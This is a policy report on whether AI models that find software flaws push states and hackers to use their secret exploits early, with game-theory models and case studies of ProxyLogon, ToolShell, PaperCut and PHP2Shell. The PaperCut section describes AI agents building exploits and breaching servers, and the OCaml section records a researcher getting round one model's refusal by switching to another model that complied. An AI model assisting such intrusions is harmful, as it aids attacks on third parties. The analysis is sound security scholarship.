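A state acts pre-emptively if it strikes because its rival is about to attack, and preventively if it strikes because its rival is growing stronger and it would rather fight now than later. Karl Mueller draws this distinction in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal while a merely preventive one usually is not. A state can also strike because its own advantage is about to expire, even if its rival is neither planning an attack nor growing stronger.

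The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain preventive war as a commitment problem. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. State A has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 60 to it. In five years B will be stronger, and A's chance will be only 30%. B could then get 60 by fighting, so it would leave A no more than 40 in any settlement. B would promise today to let A keep 65 permanently, because that leaves B with 35, and a war now is worth only 20 to it. But nothing would make B keep the promise once it was stronger. Leaving aside what the territory yields in the meantime, A does better to attack now, although both states would prefer a lasting deal.

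An expiring exploit can create the same kind of shift. If A's chance of winning is 70% with the exploit and 40% without it, a patch next month would lower A's chance by 30 points, just as a sudden growth in B's strength could. But the patch comes from a software company, so B can't promise to prevent it and may not know that it matters.

The remedies therefore differ. A state that fears an imminent attack will be reassured if its rival's forces visibly stand down, or if it is confident of surviving a first strike. A state that fears its rival will grow stronger needs limits that will still bind the rival later. Neither remedy helps much when a state has an exploit that will soon stop working. That state would feel less pressure to use it if it had a replacement, or if the dispute weren't worth an attack.

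### Two holders, one decision

The motives can also reinforce each other, as a small game shows. Each state either holds its exploit or strikes with it, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The payoffs are illustrative, with state A's listed first in each pair.

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A strikes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both hold. But if A expects B to strike, A should strike too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Let p be the probability A assigns to B striking. Holding is worth 10(1 − p) to A, and striking is worth 6(1 − p) + 2p. Striking is better when p is above 2/3, so A has to be fairly sure that B will attack before striking is worthwhile.

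Now suppose that new AI tools are likely to expose both exploits within months. Each side expects to gain less by saving its exploit, so the value of mutual holding falls from 10 to 7. Striking is now better when p is above 1/3. A suspicion that neither state would have acted on before is now enough to make striking the better choice, even though neither has become more hostile.

More generally, the cutoff is

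p* = (H − F) ÷ (H − F + 2)

where H is the value of mutual holding and F is the value of striking a rival that holds. H − F is what a side gives up by attacking a rival that would have left it alone. The 2 is what it saves by striking when its rival does. If H falls to 6, the cutoff is zero, and each side should strike whatever it expects of the other.

Schelling's multiplier appears when the states can't see each other's payoffs. Suppose each state knows its own H but knows only that its rival's H is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15. A state with an H below 6 strikes whatever its rival does, so each side faces at least a 10% chance of attack. That chance is enough to make a state with an H of 6.1 strike too, which raises the chance of attack slightly, and this feedback continues until the chance settles at about 13%.

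If the range is 5 to 9, the average falls from 10 to 7, and 25% of states would strike no matter what their rival did. When other states take account of this, the chance of attack rises to 42%. When they take account of that higher chance, it rises to 61%, and at the next step every state strikes. Three-quarters of these states would have held back if they had been sure their rivals would too.

The fall in H from 10 to 7 is an assumption, and H could rise instead. When AI exposes exploits on both sides, each state loses a weapon but also escapes a threat. H rises for a state that worries more about its rival's exploits than it values its own. That state also has a good reason to avoid conflict over the next few months, after which neither side may be able to attack. Faster discovery is most dangerous when both sides see their secrets mainly as opportunities, or when a crisis comes just before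 the patches.

### Secrets that cannot serve as threats

Nuclear powers parade their missiles because a rival that knows about them is more careful. A state that reveals a secret exploit risks losing it, but if it keeps quiet, its rival doesn't know how strong the state is and has no reason to back down.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A single zero-day in a well-maintained product falls far short of the second condition, because a patch would counter it. AI may help states meet the first, since a state that can quickly find another exploit loses less by revealing one.

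A government could also demonstrate an AI model that finds hundreds of flaws a week, without revealing any particular flaw in its rival's systems. Patching individual flaws wouldn't remove that ability, so the rival would have to search its own systems with a comparable model.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen identifies three reasons a state may reveal a secret capability in a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In each case the state gives up some surprise in the hope of avoiding a fight or fighting on better terms.

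Keeping the secret can make war more likely. In the earlier example, A and B are dividing a territory worth 100. B doesn't know about A's exploit and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war, so it won't accept less than 50. A knows its own chance is 70% and won't accept less than 60. Together they demand 110, which is more than the territory is worth. If A reveals the exploit, B will patch the hole, A's chance will drop to 40%, and B can concede less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the same danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A state may enter a confrontation unaware that its rival has already compromised its systems, so both sides expect to win.

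Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber operations usually just support other kinds of power. But during a nuclear crisis, they argue, cyberattacks on nuclear weapons or the systems leaders use to command them could undermine deterrence and make war more likely. This is because nuclear threats depend on each side knowing what the other can do, while cyberattacks depend on concealment.

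A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why an exploit against nuclear command would matter so much. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

With I at 1 and D at 100, a state with a 50% chance of success needs a prize of 102. If a secret exploit raises the chance to 90%, a prize of about 12 is enough. The rival, which doesn't know about the exploit, may raise the stakes of the dispute well above 12.

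Nobody is likely to reach 90% easily. Lindsay (2019) thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, but he says one can't overstate how hard it is to get remote access and keep covert control. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation it could never rehearse. Disabling the command network would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons. The defender can add decoys and disconnect critical systems from outside networks.

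Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. In the wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, however, overconfidence was a larger problem than fear. It encouraged players who held exploits to plan more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, while players who feared that their own nuclear command was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players in a game don't face real annihilation, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the bargaining example, where A's private confidence starts the trouble.

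### Why cyberattacks have seldom escalated

Cyber conflict has been much calmer than this theory suggests. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, give four reasons. A state that wants to retaliate may not have a suitable operation ready, since access to a particular network can take months to prepare. If it does have one, the effects are uncertain and often limited. Using it may also sacrifice something the state values more, such as the intelligence it was collecting through the same access. And because the damage is usually modest, the victim rarely has reason to respond with conventional military force.

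Later research mostly supports this view. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* concludes from decades of work that the death and destruction early writers predicted have not happened, and that digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation. Lonergan, in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, argues that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it. For example, a government under pressure to respond can disrupt a rival's computers instead of sinking a ship.

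Military strength also limits who can attack. According to the political science site Good Authority, Erik Gartzke sees cyberattack as a weapon of the strong. The United States and Israel could carry out the Stuxnet attack partly because Iran was in no position to retaliate directly.

In the game, a weaker weapon lowers F, the value of attacking a rival that holds. If secrets are expiring and H is 7, lowering F from 6 to 4 raises the cutoff from 1/3 to 3/5. Resilience can also raise the cutoff. If the victim of a surprise attack can recover and ends up with 1.5 instead of 0, each rival has less reason to strike out of fear that the other will strike first, and the cutoff goes back up to 2/3 even with F at 6. In practice, the victim's recovery would probably lower F as well.

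Fearon adds that mutual hacking may discourage attacks. A general who suspects intruders in his systems can't be confident that a complicated operation will work, and if both sides have that doubt, peace is slightly more likely. Fearon makes an exception for a state that could use AI to remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its rival's systems.

The calm record is good evidence about ordinary years but weaker evidence about a serious crisis between two well-armed states, because researchers have few such crises to study and governments presumably avoid operations they expect to escalate. Axelrod and Iliev's warning also applies, since states may be saving their most damaging exploits for such a crisis. Some reasons for restraint could also weaken. AI models broke into Hugging Face without human direction, and if that skill carries over to military networks, a state that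 wants to retaliate may no longer need months to prepare an operation.

### Spies and saboteurs in the same network

Most states that decide to use an exploit before it expires will use it to spy. An intelligence service that expects to lose access to a foreign ministry's systems will read as much as it can before then. Faster discovery of exploits by AI should therefore increase spying, which governments complain about but expect, well before it increases sabotage, let alone war.

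An intruder who is spying looks much like one who is preparing an attack. Lindsay points out that states have reasons to penetrate a rival's nuclear command both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to attack its weapons in wartime. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) examine whether preparing cyberattacks adds to the risk of escalation in a crisis between the United States and China, which they regard as one of the most likely settings for the problem.

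An intrusion is less alarming when spying is common. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will attack, and that B would certainly break into A's air-defence network first. If B breaks in 10% of the time when it isn't planning to attack, finding an intruder raises the chance of attack to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or 53%. If B breaks in 60% of the time when it isn't planning to attack, the same discovery raises the chance to only 16%. A would strike only in the first case if its cutoff for striking were a 1/3 chance of attack.

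More routine spying can thus make each intrusion less frightening, although A will find more of them. It can also make A complacent, because real preparations for an attack would look like more espionage. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described the same trade-off for radar operators, who may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, reducing the chance of one mistake generally makes the other more likely.

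### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

The advantage that a rival fears could also be an AI system. Many governments and companies are interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people, and in superintelligence, which would do them far better. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

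Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state tried to build superintelligence alone, other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. These states might begin by secretly spoiling the model's training, then move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that the threat of sabotage can deter any state from making the attempt.

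States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons they could respond with, which Germany and Iran did not.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The estimates are personal judgements, and he notes that the last two are linked, because China is less likely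 to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

RAND's Michael Mazarr and two colleagues raised several objections in 2025, which he develops in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know when to attack, because AI progress has no obvious threshold and intelligence about it is poor. Each would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and a mistake could start a war.

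Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The threat of mutual nuclear destruction kept the peace because the victim of a first strike could always retaliate, which made striking first futile. MAIM instead relies on the threat of a first strike. It makes each side believe that the other has a motive to attack, so its design is unstable by Kent and Thaler's definition unless both sides know exactly what would trigger an attack.

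Cyberattack is the mildest form of sabotage, but also the easiest to block. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Delaney draws the awkward conclusion that a supporter of MAIM should not want AI companies to have the very best security, because rivals need to be able to watch their projects and stop them without violence. Others could use the same weaknesses to steal the model.

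A state that has broken into a rival's AI company may also prefer to stay hidden. Mueller suggests that China might be content to concentrate on espionage and let the United States lead, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Sabotage would expose the access through which China was learning. This is the one-holder choice again, and as long as the stolen knowledge keeps the follower close behind, the follower is better off holding its access than using it for sabotage.

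The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter an attack. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for crippling the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and that threat is hard to make credible when nobody is sure who carried out the attack.

Whether a rival has good reason to attack depends heavily on nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AGI would not let one nuclear power disarm another, the loser of the race could still deter invasion and resist coercion over its vital interests. Mueller accepts that this may be true but warns that leaders act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least for now, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research.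 They add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. It might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

Reassurance is an alternative to threats, but it runs into the commitment problem. Delaney can hardly imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it once it had overwhelming power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues more optimistically that an imperfect promise might be enough if it reassures a rival to the point where war no longer looks like the better risk. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely less on promises and more on AI infrastructure and defences that can withstand an attack. Resilience seems the easiest of these proposals to start with, since a country can build it without trusting anyone else.

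### Leads that last a few months

OpenAI apparently needed less than four months to catch up with Claude Mythos Preview. If every AI lead is that short, the follower has less to fear. Delaney lists this among the reasons China might never resort to sabotage, since no decisive gap would open up if China could copy or steal enough to stay nearly equal. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, which would give both sides time to adjust.

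The leader's position is different because its own advantage is expiring. Mueller mentions that a state with AGI might attack to preserve its lead. A leader could be tempted to use its advantage if it expects to stay ahead for only four months, but it can wait if it expects to stay ahead for ten years.

What a state can do with a lead in AI depends on how quickly it can turn that lead into something useful. A better drone design needs factories, training and new tactics, as Fearon stresses, and rivals may have the same AI before the first drone flies. A lead in finding software flaws can be used much sooner. In four months, an intelligence service with the best model could search a rival's most important systems and build a set of exploits that the rival can't yet find for itself. The rival may know roughly when it will have a comparable model and can start patching. The exploits would be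 most useful in the weeks before then, which is also when the rival would have most reason to fear an attack.

It is uncertain who will gain in the end as such models spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model may help find flaws and another may help write patches, and that the outcome depends on how the two interact. If the follower's first capable model goes to its defenders, the leader loses its exploits and both sides can relax somewhat. If it goes to the follower's attackers instead, both sides hold exploits and each has to worry about the other.

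Fear of a shared disaster may not restrain either side. In the nuclear formula, a larger D, the size of the disaster, raises the prize needed to justify a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that D makes no difference in a race to deploy AGI, but the paper assumes that waiting does not reduce the risk from a rival that goes ahead. If one side's waiting makes the other slow down, or gives both time to make their systems safer, D matters again. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation, particularly on limiting the spread of dangerous systems.

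## Whether an announcement sets off attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and planned to have 40 partner organisations use it to find and fix software flaws. Kei, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, then posted a question there, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*. Kei, who claims no substantial background in security, reasoned that holders of zero-days might now expect to lose them soon and would want to get as much out of them as they could first. The period after the announcement could then be unusually dangerous even if nobody misused the model.

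Kei also gave three reasons for doubt. The model might not find the kinds of flaws that agencies value most. The best occasions for using a zero-day might be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting for them is still right. And holders who expect to get similar AI tools might care less about the zero-days they already have. Another doubt raised in the discussion was that anyone who had followed AI's progress over the previous six months could have seen this coming, so the best-informed holders may have learned very little from the announcement.

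The point about new tools partly weakens Kei's conclusion, because being able to replace a secret lowers the threshold for using it. But a holder with good replacements was probably already using its secrets for modest gains, so an announcement would change its behaviour less. Easy replacement should therefore mean more attacks in ordinary times and a smaller increase after an announcement.

### What each kind of news tells an attacker

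A company can announce that a capability exists, that a particular flaw exists, or that a patch is out, and attackers learn something different from each.

News of an AI capability, such as finding browser flaws, matters mainly to those who already hold secrets, because it lowers their estimate of how long those secrets will last. The news doesn't reveal which secrets they will lose or when, and it gives nobody a flaw to exploit.

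If a company says that its email server has a serious flaw and that a fix will arrive on Tuesday, anyone who already knows about the flaw has until then to use it before the fix is available. Everyone else learns which product to search and that there is a serious flaw to find.

A patch reveals the flaw to attackers who did not know about it. An attacker who already knew now has to reach the remaining unpatched machines before their owners update them and before other attackers draw attention to the flaw.

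A burst of attacks after an announcement can come from attackers who already knew of the flaw and are hurrying to use it, or from newcomers who have just learned of it. Attackers who already knew have a working exploit from the start and have often used it quietly before the news. Newcomers need time to build or copy an exploit, and they tend to leave failed attempts behind. Attacks that begin before any public news are harder to interpret, because the attackers could also have learned of the flaw through a leak or found it independently.

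The best-documented cases all involve news of a flaw or a patch, so they are only indirect evidence on Kei's question. An intelligence service that used a zero-day early because of Mythos Preview would not explain why it acted when it did, and the attack would look much like any other.

### A secret with a deadline

The following example is original to this report. A holder has a secret that it can use only once and that never expires if unused. Each period, the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 with equal probability, and a gain next period is worth 0.9 times the same gain now.

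With no deadline, the best policy is to wait for a 32. The secret is then worth 21.3. Keeping it for another period is therefore worth 0.9 × 21.3, or 19.2, more than the holder would get by using it on a 16. The chance that a 32 comes up within four periods is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%.

Now suppose the holder learns that the secret will certainly die after four periods. The way to solve this is to start at the end:

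- In the fourth period the holder uses the secret whatever the stakes, because it will soon be worthless. The average gain is 10.5.
- In the third, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10.5, or 9.45. The holder uses the secret on a 16 or a 32 and keeps it on an 8.
- In the second and the first, waiting is worth 12.9 and 14.9. Both are below 16, so the holder again acts on a 16 or a 32.

The chance of an attack within four periods rises from 52% to 100%. In about one case in five, the holder uses up the secret on stakes of 8 or less, which it would never have considered before. The secret is still worth 17.9 to the holder at the start, so most of the harm from the deadline falls on the targets.

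Few holders face a deadline this certain. A vendor's AI search might miss the flaw, leaving the secret with no deadline. Let q be the chance that a search at the end of the fourth period finds the flaw and makes the secret worthless. Waiting in the last period is then worth 19.2 × (1 − q), which falls below 16 only when q is more than one in six, or about 17%. Below that level, the holder keeps waiting for a 32, as it would with no deadline.

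| Chance q that the search finds the flaw | Lowest stakes worth using in the last period | Chance of use within four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 52% |
| 20% | 16 | 61% |
| 50% | 16 | 75% |
| 70% | 8 | 85% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Kei's doubt about overlap concerns q, the share of an agency's secret flaws that AI search also finds. If the search finds one in ten, the agency has no reason to change anything. If it finds half, the agency should be willing to use its secrets on somewhat less important occasions. It should use a secret on any occasion, however minor, only if q is above about 95%.

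The doubt about the gap between ordinary and excellent occasions is also well founded. If each level of stakes were four times the one below, running from 1 to 1,024, the holder would wait for the top level unless q exceeded 58%. A service saving an exploit for a war could rationally accept quite a large risk of losing it before using it.

But holders act on their estimate of q, and after a restricted release many of them have to guess. The NSA could test its own secrets against Mythos Preview, but most services had no access to the model and knew only that it had found thousands of flaws. A service that overestimated q might use a secret that the search would have missed.

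The example allows only one use, but a spy can often use the same exploit many times. Until the deadline is near, the spy keeps the number of targets small to avoid notice. In the last few days, exposure hardly matters because the secret will soon be useless anyway, so the spy can break into everything within reach. Such a rush would appear as a jump in the number of victims, many of them unimportant.

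### Exchange and SharePoint

Something close to that happened in 2021 to Microsoft Exchange, an email server that organisations run on their own machines. On 5 January, a researcher at the Taiwanese firm Devcore told Microsoft about flaws in it that became known as ProxyLogon. The security company Volexity later traced attacks that used them back to 3 January, and Microsoft attributed the early attacks to a Chinese state group it calls Hafnium.

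For most of January and February, the attackers chose their targets carefully. According to a timeline by the journalist Brian Krebs, the attacks became a mass campaign on 26 and 27 February. The security company ESET saw several other espionage groups start using the flaws between 28 February and the release of the patch on 2 March. In the days after the patch, at least ten groups were using them.

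If the original attackers knew that a fix was coming, their behaviour in late February matches what the deadline example predicts. The groups that joined in the last three days probably had not been holding the same flaws in reserve for months, since it would then be a strange coincidence that they all started at once. ESET also ruled out that they had worked from the patch, which did not exist yet. More likely, someone had just given them the details.

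One possible source was Microsoft's partner programme, which gives security companies advance details of flaws so that their products can block attacks as soon as a patch comes out. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked demonstration code that Microsoft sent out on 23 February. Such a leak could explain how the newcomers learned of the flaw and why Hafnium, the original group, hurried, since it would have learned that a patch was coming.

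The same suspicion arose over SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. In May 2025 a researcher broke into it on stage at a hacking contest in Berlin, using flaws that became known as ToolShell. Anyone who followed the contest then knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw, but not what it was. Microsoft issued a patch on 8 July and later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July.

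Dustin Childs, who works for the contest's organiser, said that Microsoft had notified its partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was looking into a leak, and the company later stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries, including China, that require firms to report flaws to the government. The dates make a leak plausible but don't prove it. An attacker could also have gone looking for the flaw after the contest and found it within seven weeks.

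The largest wave began around 18 July, when attackers used a variation that worked even on servers with the July patch. Someone who had studied the patch could have seen that it was incomplete. Microsoft named three Chinese groups among the attackers. There is little sign that any of them knew of the flaws before the contest, so ToolShell looks much more like the use of newly learned secrets than of old ones.

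### PaperCut and the four-hour exploit

There is unusually clear evidence that the attacker was a newcomer in one attack in August 2026. PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August the company warned customers that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in the software. The warning gave no technical details, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). On 28 August PaperCut released an emergency patch, the security firm watchTowr found a way around it, and PaperCut released a second patch the same day.

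GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy machines across the internet to record attacks, reconstructed what one likely Russian-speaking attacker did next. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded the warning and copies of the software from before and after the patch. The attacker ran AI agents using OpenAI's Codex software and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some agents compared the two versions and developed exploits, while others compiled lists of targets. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the attacker had control of a real victim's server in Australia.

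The main campaign started the next morning and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September it had reached at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, though the attacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations.

This attacker was clearly not using up an old secret. The workspace was empty four days after the warning, and GreyNoise had seen the same internet address attacking other companies' products since early July. The campaign also lacked the care that the owner of a valuable secret would take. The agents broke into machines in several of the 28 countries that the attacker had listed to avoid.

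Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* similarly found that AI greatly reduced the human work needed to develop an exploit, keep track of hundreds of targets and retry failures, but contributed no new method of attack. The saving in work helps people who start with nothing the most. Someone who already had a working PaperCut exploit in July didn't need help writing one, though the agents might have helped them keep track of targets.

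Someone had such an exploit before the warning. *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Huntress found signs of it at two customers, where the intruders had mostly been looking around the systems. SecurityWeek's *PaperCut Exploitation Escalates to Active Intrusions* described a shift from reconnaissance to hands-on intrusion once the flaw was public.

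If the early intruders made that shift themselves, they were old holders hurrying to attack before the patch shut them out. They still had many targets, since 47% of tracked installations remained unpatched on 30 August. But newcomers could have produced the same change in the overall pattern. Much of the first activity watchTowr recorded after the warning was fairly harmless scanning, which suggests many people had only just started to look.

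### When a rumour is enough

The PaperCut attacker had a patch to study. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, found that attackers may need much less than a patch.

Open-source developers normally discuss a fix in public before they release it. Willison (2026) reports that after OCaml developers shared one such fix, a website received probes for the flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy would have expected the probes to take a few days, which is why releasing a fix within a week or two used to be reasonable. The speed suggests that automated programs watch public code for anything that looks like a security fix.

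He then tried the search himself and found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not refuse. He concluded that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch.

The ten-minute probes followed a fix that anyone could read, so they show how quickly attackers notice a patch that developers haven't released yet. Only his own experiment tested a rumour, and it was a single trial by an expert who already knew the answer. That knowledge may have helped him word the hint and recognise success. An outsider with the same hint might have chased several wrong leads first.

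The result is still believable, because a hint makes a search much smaller. If it costs $20,000 for an AI agent to search a whole project, a hint that limits the search to one-fiftieth of the code cuts the cost to $400. A searcher who knows that a flaw exists also has reason to keep looking after a first failure.

A vague warning may therefore protect users for only a short time. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, told hosting companies about a flaw that let outsiders skip the login, but gave little other detail. They released the patched version about four hours later. According to rfxn, a site that publishes tools for hosting companies, its team worked out the flaw from the patch that evening, and watchTowr published a working exploit 27 hours after the first notice. Both teams had the patch, so this case doesn't show what attackers can do with a vague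 warning alone.

Rumours of a flaw mostly help attackers who didn't already know about it. An attacker who already holds the secret learns from a rumour that it may soon stop being useful, which is a reason to hurry. But other attackers may now find the flaw within hours and start using it noisily, leaving the holder very little quiet time to choose its last few targets.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 a rumour spread about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. Two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a server. They affected versions going back more than a decade, so an intelligence service could in principle have kept them secret for years.

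The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how PHP's developers came to see that the problem was serious. One of them had seen the first signs in 2024, but nobody had a concrete way to exploit it, and work on a fix kept stalling. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use it to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz reported more ways to attack it on 24 August.

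Three reports in two weeks are evidence for a high q, at least in heavily used open-source code, but the reports aren't fully independent. *Patch the Planet* mentions that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Calif and OpenAI may well have relied on similar models. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. That scan apparently did not reveal how dangerous the problem was, since the Foundation credits the later reports with making its full impact clear. Someone holding this flaw could therefore have kept it secret through one AI search, only for the next to expose it.

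The developers kept the flaws under embargo for ten weeks while they wrote the fixes and companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. Each extra person who knows about an embargoed flaw raises the risk of a leak. If 100 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 39%.

At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, and a user of the forum Hacker News posted some information about them. The developers released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Several European institutions, including French public administrations and the University of Vienna, took websites offline until they could update them.

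Amazon's analysts then searched the past records of MadPot, the company's network of decoy machines, and found an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service, and Amazon could not determine how the attacker had learned about the flaws.

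One explanation is that someone who had known about the vulnerability for some time hurried to use it before the fix. That person would have needed to know a fix was coming, which points to a leak from the embargo. It fits at least as well that someone had just obtained the details and was trying them out, or that someone discovered the vulnerability independently with an AI model.

Attackers do sometimes use valuable secret flaws on decoys. In 2025, Amazon's decoys recorded attempts to use a Citrix flaw before its disclosure. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* attributes these attempts to an advanced attacker with custom malware and access to several undisclosed flaws. Attacks shortly before a disclosure can also be ordinary use of a secret that happened to be about to become public.

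The attempts on 21 October are easier to explain. Amazon saw the first at about 02:00 GMT, roughly 11 hours after the leak and 12 hours before the flaws became public. More followed over the next six hours, and differences between them suggested several attackers. People who knew little more than that PHP had a serious flaw seem to have gone looking for it at once, which fits Madhavapeddy's finding. The rumour clearly set off attempts, but Amazon could not tell whether they would have worked on real systems, so the rumour may not have given anyone a working exploit.

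The patch set off far more attacks. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Attackers who already knew about the flaw could not have produced this growth. Researchers had published demonstration exploits that anyone could copy.

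Most of these attempts probably achieved nothing. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts about 209,000 attempts against the company's sensors in the first week, from only 414 addresses. No attempt took control of one of the company's deliberately vulnerable machines until 28 October, a week after the patch. The number of attempts after an announcement is therefore a poor measure of damage, and owners of ordinary websites had more time to update than Prince's figures suggest.

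Some attackers succeeded elsewhere. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes a campaign linked to China that used PHP2Shell exploits against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network connected to the US government. The attackers may have known about the flaws before they became public, but they didn't need to, because a state group can use a newly public flaw on targets that haven't updated without risking any of its own secrets.

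## What happened after the restricted releases of 2026

Kei asked about one announcement, but AI companies released several models with strong hacking abilities in 2026, some only to selected users. Each release gave holders of secret flaws a reason to expect that others would soon find the same flaws. If many holders rushed to use them, the year's attack records should show some sign of it.

### From about 50 organisations to the public

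Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 other organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

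The model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Each hash is a string of characters calculated from the details of a flaw. It doesn't reveal the flaw, but Anthropic can use it later to prove what it knew in April. An intelligence service with a secret iPhone exploit could therefore tell that the model had found flaws in the iPhone's operating system, but not whether they included the one its exploit relied on.

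OpenAI released its general model, GPT-5.5, in late April and began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

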